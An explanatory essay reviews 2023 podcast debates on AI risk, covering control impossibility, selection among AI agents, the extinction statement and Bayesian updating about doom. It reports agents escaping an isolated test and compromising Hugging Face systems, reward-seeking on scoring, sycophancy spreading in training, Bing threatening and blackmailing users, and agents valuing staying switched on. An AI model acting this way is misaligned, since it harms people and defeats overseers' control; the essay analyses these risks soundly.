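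The near-term danger Labenz could demonstrate most directly was spear phishing, a fraud in which the attacker tailors messages to one victim. GPT-4 would play the fraudster in a conversation, and he said his simple prompt for this still worked months after the model's public release. This supports part of Leahy's case, since GPT-4 was made helpful first and its restraint was a thin later addition. But a person misusing an obedient model is a different problem from a model pursuing its own aims.

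The second Labenz episode, on 11 May, moved from the economy to catastrophic risk. Hendrycks, who appeared a month later, connected the two subjects by treating the replacement of workers as an early stage of the process by which people might lose control.

### An impossibility argument

Leahy thought the methods of 2023 were inadequate. Roman Yampolskiy has argued that some kinds of control are impossible with any method. The Future of Life Institute's topic list gives about ten minutes of the 26 May interview to "impossibility results for AI". One of them appears in Yampolskiy's *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), as a proof by contradiction:

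1. A superintelligent system is, by definition, smarter than any person.
2. Suppose a person could always predict exactly what it would decide.
3. That person could then make the same decisions.
4. Anyone who can make all the same decisions is at least as smart as the system.
5. This contradicts the definition, so nobody can always predict what the system will decide.

Even if every step of the argument holds, it rules out only exact prediction of every decision. Yampolskiy accepts that people might know a system's final goal without knowing how it will get there. A weak chess player cannot predict a grandmaster's moves but can predict the result and check that every move is legal. Similarly, developers might guarantee that a system never does certain things without foreseeing what it will do. A computer can also confirm that each step of a formal proof follows from the previous ones, even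 if nobody could have predicted the proof.

I think this reply shows that the argument doesn't prove control is impossible. A practical difficulty remains, because the rules of chess and logic are exact and nobody has written an equally exact definition of harm. Yampolskiy argues in other work that people also face limits in verifying and explaining such systems.

The first fifteen minutes of the interview covered objections to AI safety, many of which Yampolskiy had collected and answered in *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021). When people say that superintelligence is too far away to worry about, he replies that safety may take even longer to work out, and that the forecast may be wrong. His answer to the claim that we can always switch off a dangerous system is that computer viruses are already hard to get rid of, and they are far less capable than the systems he has in mind. The first answer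 is strong. The second works for software that has spread to many machines, but a large model needs specialised hardware, which its owner can still disconnect in the early stages.

Docker and Yampolskiy also discussed whether AI accidents would increase. Yampolskiy had predicted in 2016 that failures would become more frequent and more serious. By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. In the best-known case, in July, agents left a supposedly isolated security test and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Whoever Defines the Reward Defines the Intelligence* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that OpenAI had relaxed some of the usual restrictions for the test.

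No incident on this scale was on record in 2023, so Yampolskiy appears to have been right about how serious incidents would become. Whether they have become more frequent is harder to judge, because companies now run far more agents and disclose more of what goes wrong. The evaluation group METR concluded in August that the agents mainly seemed to be trying to learn how the test was scored, which resembles what Højmark and colleagues found. But one of those colleagues, Bronson Schoen, has warned against treating the two as the same. The models in their study had almost certainly not been trained to work with other agents, and those in the Hugging Face incident did not always act like simple reward-seekers.

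### Natural selection among AI systems

Hendrycks argued that evolution applies to AI, whatever the training method. The June episode spent about 25 minutes on this argument, according to the Future of Life Institute's topic list, and Hendrycks sets out the reasoning in his March paper. Natural selection needs three conditions, formulated by the biologist Richard Lewontin, and none of them requires genes: individuals must differ (variation), later ones must resemble earlier ones (retention), and some kinds must spread faster than others (differential fitness).

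Competing companies would meet all three. They would adapt AI agents to different jobs and give them different rules, build new agents by modifying or imitating successful ones, and drop agents that lost money. Hendrycks expected selfish agents to win. He called behaviour selfish if it spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends this or is aware of it. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), a later paper he co-wrote, also counts an AI as selfish if it helps to build more intelligent but less understandable successors, because this reduces human control.

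Suppose two firms have equal shares of a market. Firm A tells its agents never to break the law. Firm B tells its agents not to get caught breaking it, which is Hendrycks's own example of a weak rule. If the occasional profitable offence lets B's business grow 10 per cent more than A's each quarter (an invented figure), the ratio of B's share to A's is multiplied by 1.1 every quarter. B has 52.4 per cent of the market after one quarter, 68 per cent after two years and 87 per cent after five. Firm A can keep losing share or adopt B's rule. If it adopts the rule, every agent in the market follows the looser standard, even though A's managers never wanted it.

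Hendrycks relies on the Price equation, which describes the same process in general terms. If individuals keep their traits, the average level of a trait changes by the covariance between the trait and relative fitness. In the first quarter of the example, that covariance is 0.024, equal to the rise from 50 to 52.4 per cent.

The example also shows how to stop the process. If fines cost B more than its offences earn, the covariance turns negative and the honest agents spread. But fines fall only on offences that someone detects, so weak enforcement favours agents that hide their offences well. Hendrycks proposed giving agents better objectives, but warned that objectives cannot select against all deception, so he also proposed constraints on what agents may do, inspection of their internal workings, and regulation. His lecture slides also describe a "Leviathan", a group of agents that polices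 the rest. Coordination between companies or countries would help too, by weakening the competition that drives selection.

According to the slides, the usual reasons animals evolved to cooperate would not lead AI systems to cooperate with humans. Repaying favours makes sense only while humans have something to offer in return, and helping relatives makes sense only between individuals that share information, which AI systems and humans hardly do.

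The weakest step in the argument is the one from "selfish", in Hendrycks's broad sense, to dangerous. An agent that takes over a job counts as selfish under his definition, yet it may be safe and obedient. Customers also do much of the selecting, and many of them will pay for an agent that obeys the law, just as breeders chose dogs that did not bite. Hendrycks says in his slides that this is a matter of degree, which depends on how much competition and variation there is. That seems right, and it makes the conclusion much less certain than the paper's title suggests.

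### Does AI need to have evolved?

Yann LeCun had objected to this line of thought before Hendrycks wrote. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that animals want to survive and dominate because they evolved to, and that AI, which did not evolve, has no such instinct unless somebody builds one in.

Hendrycks replies that selection among AI systems is only beginning, and that an agent with almost any goal has a reason to keep running, since it cannot achieve the goal once switched off. Research in 2026 added a further reply, that training is itself a kind of selection. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derived the Price equation for reinforcement learning, with a model's possible answers as the population. They trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic, added a user's suggested answer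 to each question, and rewarded only correct answers. When the suggestions in training were right at least half the time, the model ended up following almost every wrong suggestion in later tests. Agreement with the user spread because it often coincided with being correct, even though agreement itself earned no reward.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports a similar pattern on a larger scale. An equation from population genetics, with one constant fitted to a single training run, predicted the gains in different kinds of reward across 318 runs, with a correlation of 0.79. It is the same type of equation as the one that describes the two firms, with reward in place of profit.

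These results undercut LeCun's assumption that a bad trait has to be built in, but they do not show that a survival instinct will appear. Traits spread in training when they go together with reward, and developers choose the reward, whereas no single company controls the market in Hendrycks's argument. Developers could in principle find the pressure behind a bad trait and remove it. With that aim, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, sets out a method for measuring such pressures. Its framework also predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work everywhere, such as seeking reward. A simpler mathematical model in *Physics of RL* gives a similar result. If this prediction is right, the obvious remedy for Leahy's problem, training on a wider range of situations, could make it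 worse.

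## The extinction statement and how people change their minds about AI risk

The extinction statement from Hendrycks's organisation, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), is 22 words long. It opens "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and places that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. CAIS explains on the statement's page, *Statement on AI Risk*, that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks. It also wanted to create common knowledge, so that experts who were privately worried would know how many others were. In their announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, the organisers said they hoped to move the subject further into the Overton window, the range of opinions a person can express without seeming extreme.

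More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed the statement (Roose, 2023, *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*). They included the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google that month, also signed, as did Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, whom FLI had consulted on the pause letter. *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), also lists professors from Chinese universities and specialists in pandemics, climate and nuclear technology. CAIS checked signatures by email or personal contact, whereas FLI's letter had included false names in its first days. Neither Elon Musk nor anyone from Meta's leadership signed.

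Hendrycks told Roose that CAIS kept the text short to unite people who disagreed about what the danger was or how to prevent it. He said that listing thirty proposed measures would have diluted the message, and he hoped that policies would follow. The short text avoided Altman's objection to the pause letter, for example. He had complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause", and the new text didn't call for a pause.

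Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, gave a less flattering explanation: company leaders could sign because the statement made their technology sound powerful without limiting what they did next. Both explanations can be true, since a text with no details to object to also commits nobody to anything. The signatures are therefore good evidence that hundreds of informed people were willing to treat extinction as a serious possibility in public, though they are weak evidence of what those people would give up to prevent it. The statement also gives no probability, so people who put the risk at 1 per cent and people who put it at 90 per cent could both sign.

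### Objections to the statement

Emily Bender, who had also criticised the pause letter, wrote on Twitter that people should worry about the harm companies were already doing in the name of AI, "not abt Skynet", the killer computer in the *Terminator* films. In another tweet, which the Columbia Journalism Review quoted, she accused the industry of pointing at a monster to distract people from data theft, energy use and bias. Meyer added that AI could damage a whole society without killing anyone, as social media had, and that moral panics rarely produce good policy.

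CAIS had anticipated the charge that the statement would distract from present harms. In its press release, CAIS said it was crucial to address the harms people already feel, and Hendrycks named misinformation and malicious use among the immediate risks. But none of this appears in the one-sentence statement that newspapers printed. The environmentalist Bill McKibben, who signed, had more reason than most to fear that AI would draw public attention away from his cause. He told Meyer that he had watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years earlier and still hoped it might deal with one such problem in time.

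Others doubted the signatories' motives. The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) cited its columnist Brian Merchant, who had argued in March that apocalyptic talk helped Altman's marketing. It also cited the technology writer Alex Kantrowitz, who called CAIS's funding opaque and wondered whether the campaign was connected to executives' calls for regulation. The paper recalled that Facebook had asked for regulation and then had a say when the laws were written. CAIS did not immediately answer the paper's question about its funders.

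Commercial interest might explain Altman's signature, but it is a poor explanation for Hinton's, since he had just left Google to speak more freely, and it does not explain the climate scientists' at all. Holly Elmore of PauseAI, which campaigns for an indefinite global halt, addressed the suspicion of hidden motives in a later episode of the podcast, *Holly Elmore on Pausing AI, Hardware Overhang, Safety Research, and Protesting*. Elmore argued that people look for a hidden motive because they cannot imagine believing in such a risk and carrying on anyway. Elmore thinks the executives do believe in the danger, but tolerate more risk than most people and expect an enormous reward.

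The Future of Life Institute's topic list does not show whether Hendrycks and Docker discussed the statement in the June episode, but Hendrycks connected it to his evolutionary argument in print. His essay *Survival of the Fittest* (Hendrycks, 2023), in TIME's issue of 12 June, begins with the experts' warning, then describes a chief executive who lets an AI assistant draft emails and gives it more and more control as it improves.

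### Public attention

Good figures on public opinion that spring are scarce. CAIS cited a recent poll in which 61 per cent of Americans believed that AI threatens humanity's future, but gave no pollster, question wording or sample size. Elmore recalled that polls soon after the pause letter found majority support for regulating AI and mostly favourable views of the pause, but also gave no figures. These polls suggest that worry was common, but showing that it had surged would require an earlier poll with the same question. The surge is easier to see in politics. In May, Altman, Hassabis and Amodei met President Biden and Vice President Harris to discuss regulation, shortly before Altman's Senate testimony.

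An AP-NORC survey of US adults in October 2026, titled *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, shows that unease about AI has lasted. It asked about speed, so its result cannot be compared with the 61 per cent to show a trend.

Leahy thought the attention was good on balance, at least so far. In his April interview, he said the public misunderstood many things about AI but grasped the simple idea of not driving into an abyss. He found machine-learning professors much more resistant and attributed this to their salaries. He warned that public attention could still turn harmful very easily.

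Docker then suggested, in OpenAI's favour, that releasing GPT-4 might have helped. The release had alarmed people, which brought money and political interest to AI safety, and GPT-4 was not itself dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe. Leahy granted that the argument had some merit but called it "4D chess", a plan too clever to rely on. He said it would make sense only if OpenAI had a theory that predicted where the danger began, and nobody had one. He compared each release without such a theory to a round of Russian roulette, which five out of six players will say is fine.

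Leahy was mainly objecting that nobody knew the odds. Taken literally, a one-in-six risk per release is too high. The chance of getting through ten releases would be (5/6)¹⁰, or about 16 per cent, and the laboratories have released more than ten stronger models since. This calculation assumes that the risk is the same for every model, which it may not be.

### Carlsmith on predictable updating

Leahy and Docker discussed how a new model alarms the public. Joe Carlsmith asked whether it should in his essay *Predictable updating about AI risk* (Carlsmith, 2023), which came out on 8 May. His interview with Docker followed in June. A machine-made transcript of the interview gets both men's names wrong in the first lines.

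Carlsmith had noticed that he and others often became more worried about existential risk after trying a new AI system and being impressed by it. That is reasonable if the progress surprised them, but if they had expected it, they should have been that worried already.

Carlsmith reasons as a Bayesian, someone who treats beliefs as probabilities and revises them as evidence arrives. A Bayesian can sometimes predict which way a belief will move, though people often think this is impossible. Carlsmith gives the example of a voter about to open the newspaper who is 99 per cent sure that a candidate has won. There is a 99 per cent chance that her confidence will rise by one point and a 1 per cent chance that it will fall by 99. She can predict that it will probably rise, but the theory requires only that the average change be zero, which it is.

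His main example concerned GPT-6, which was hypothetical in 2023 and has since been released. Suppose a person thinks GPT-6 is 80 per cent likely to be "scary smart", and puts the chance of catastrophe at 50 per cent if it is and 10 per cent if it is not. Their overall estimate today should be 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 10, or 42 per cent. But from a distance, the same person might put the chance of catastrophe from a scary smart model at only 20 per cent, which gives 18 per cent overall. If that guess jumps to 50 per cent when the model arrives as expected, the earlier guess was too low.

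Carlsmith thinks he made this mistake. In a 2021 report he put the risk of catastrophe by 2070 at 5 per cent and the chance of sufficiently advanced AI by then at 65 per cent, which implies a risk of about 8 per cent if such AI arrives. He realised soon afterwards that he would be far more frightened than an 8 per cent risk implied if he faced a machine that outdid people at science, strategy and persuasion, and he more than doubled his estimate.

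He blames the gap between intellectual belief and gut feeling. When someone first mentioned AI risk to him at a picnic in 2013, he laughed and asked whether it was like the film *I, Robot*. The arguments later persuaded him, but the danger still felt unreal, and for years he took that feeling as a sign that the arguments might be wrong. He told Docker that gut feelings evolved to notice real tigers, whereas clever talk may be mostly about belonging to a group. Then ChatGPT appeared, governments took notice, and events began to match models he had made years before. He now gives the feeling of unreality less weight.

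### How far worry can rise

The averaging rule limits the chance that a person will become more worried in the future. Let p be a person's present credence in a catastrophe, q some higher credence, and r the chance that the person will one day hold q or more. The present credence equals the average of the possible future credences, each weighted by its probability. The futures in which credence is at least q contribute at least r × q to that average, and the others cannot contribute less than zero. So p is at least r × q, and r is at most p/q.

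This proves the limit for any single future date. It also holds for the chance of *ever* reaching q. If we freeze the credence the first time it reaches q, the average doesn't change, because a Bayesian's expected future credence always equals the present one. The same sum then works for the frozen value. The general result is the optional stopping theorem, and the same step appears in a comment on *But… Why would p(doom) move like Brownian motion*, applied to a related problem.

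Someone who puts the risk at 1 per cent can therefore have at most a 1 in 10 chance of ever reaching 10 per cent, and even that requires their estimate to fall to zero in the other nine cases. The same rule applies to pessimists. A person 99.99 per cent sure of doom must think there is at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever dropping to 99 per cent.

Carlsmith applied this to people who wait to worry until experts speak up, as they did in the extinction statement. Suppose that in 2020 a sceptic put the risk at 1 in 1,000 because few leading scientists had spoken up, but would have raised it to 1 in 20 if many did. By the rule, the sceptic should have thought the chance of such a warning was at most 1 in 50. If the sceptic thought a warning was more likely than that, 1 in 1,000 was too low even while the experts were silent. Carlsmith admitted to Docker that other people's opinions affected him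 too. Part of him had hoped that when the world finally examined the argument, someone would point out an obvious flaw.

### A Millennium Prize problem

In the interview, Carlsmith imagined a future model that could solve Millennium Prize problems, famous mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. Suppose a sceptic gives this a 1 in 1,000 chance but would put the chance of catastrophe at 1 per cent if it happened. That possibility alone adds 1/1,000 × 1/100 to the average of the sceptic's possible future credences, so their credence today must be at least 1 in 100,000. A sceptic who says one in a million has made an arithmetic error, whether or not AI is dangerous.

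One of the seven was the Riemann hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

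This counts heavily against the capability forecast of anyone who gave such an event a 1 in 1,000 chance. The 1 per cent, which Carlsmith assumed for the example, is the risk the sceptic would see in a model that could do this. Someone who always expected AI to master mathematics, and thought that harmless, has no reason to be more alarmed by the proof. The proof also doesn't show what a system would try to do if it had money and computers, or whether its developers could stop it. But a sceptic who said beforehand that such a result would put the risk at 1 per cent should now hold that estimate or explain what has changed.

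### Capability and danger

Docker made much the same objection in June 2023. He asked why being impressed by a chatbot, which shows that AI is capable, should make anyone think AI is dangerous. Carlsmith replied that capability and danger are closely connected, because the fear was always of systems so capable that people could not stop them if they pursued the wrong goals. He accepted that worry could fall as capability grew if safety research advanced fast enough, but he did not think that was happening.

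Docker pressed him on what he would think if companies kept releasing stronger models and no disaster followed. Carlsmith said he would not take much comfort from that, because nobody had predicted that the models of 2023 would destroy the world. The prediction, he said, was about a threshold of capability that those models had not reached. This is also the best defence of Leahy's roulette analogy, since we can learn little about releases above the threshold from harmless releases below it.

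Docker pointed out, and Carlsmith agreed, that the theory is hard to test if everything looks fine until the moment everyone dies, because there is nothing to learn from along the way. But Carlsmith would be surprised by a world like that, because some evidence usually appears beforehand. He thought a catastrophe was more likely to follow clear warnings, with companies continuing despite them because they were competing.

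His example of a warning was Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which threatened users and tried to blackmail people in February 2023. He called its behaviour closer to play-acting and did not think it was pursuing a plan. He was troubled that training had produced something capable and strange that its makers did not understand, and that Microsoft had released it too early to compete. Leahy was less interested, and answered "Not in the ways I care about" when Docker asked him whether Bing was less aligned than ChatGPT.

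Bing's behaviour is weak evidence about loss of control because, as Meyer's newsletter noted, users had often coaxed chatbots into such behaviour. It is better evidence about haste, which can be judged without a theory of what goes on inside the model. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a security test, which came closer to the kind of warning Carlsmith had in mind.

### When worry should fall

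If warnings count as evidence of danger, their absence has to count as evidence against it. Carlsmith once overheard someone say they would accept empirical arguments for concern but only theoretical ones for comfort, and he answers in his essay that evidence does not work like that. Suppose, using invented figures, that a person puts the risk at 10 per cent and expects a serious warning within five years with a probability of 70 per cent if the danger is real and 20 per cent if it is not. The overall chance of a warning is 25 per cent, and a warning would raise the person's estimate of the risk to 28 per cent. Five years without one, which is three times as likely, would lower it to 4 per cent. The probability-weighted average is still 10 per cent, but the person will probably end up less worried.

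People who think AGI is likely but probably survivable should instead expect to grow more worried as it gets closer. Carlsmith illustrated this with an example from the researcher Katja Grace, about a boat on a river. There is an 80 per cent chance of a waterfall ahead and, if there is one, a 10 per cent chance that it is big enough to kill, so the risk of death is 8 per cent. If there is no waterfall, there will be a sign a mile downstream. The passengers will most likely see no sign, and their estimate of the risk should then rise to 10 per cent. The rise should be small, though, and passengers who jump to 50 per cent when they see no sign did not believe their first estimate.

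This argument works only if the later, more frightened judgement is the better one. People with a phobia of flying know they will rate a crash as more likely once they are on the plane, but they would be foolish to adopt that estimate at home. Carlsmith trusts his future self about AI because that self will have seen more, though he calls this a judgement call. A sceptic who expects a wave of public panic can reasonably refuse to share it in advance.

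He was also wary of the numbers themselves. A person asked for the probability that the next US president will be a potato might say one in 10⁵⁰ and then, a second later, one in 10⁴⁰. Under the rule, such a large change should almost never happen, but the person never had a precise belief. Very small probabilities about AI may be just as imprecise. Carlsmith also warned against Leahy's slogan "just update all the way, bro", if it was taken to mean that anyone whose estimate is rising should go straight to certainty.

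He told Docker that it was reasonable to demand strong evidence for any story about the end of the world. People who predicted disaster from population growth were badly wrong, though he found their argument simpler and, at first sight, more compelling than the one about AI. He advised people who discover that their old estimate was far too low or far too high to say "oops" and change it rather than defend it for the sake of consistency.
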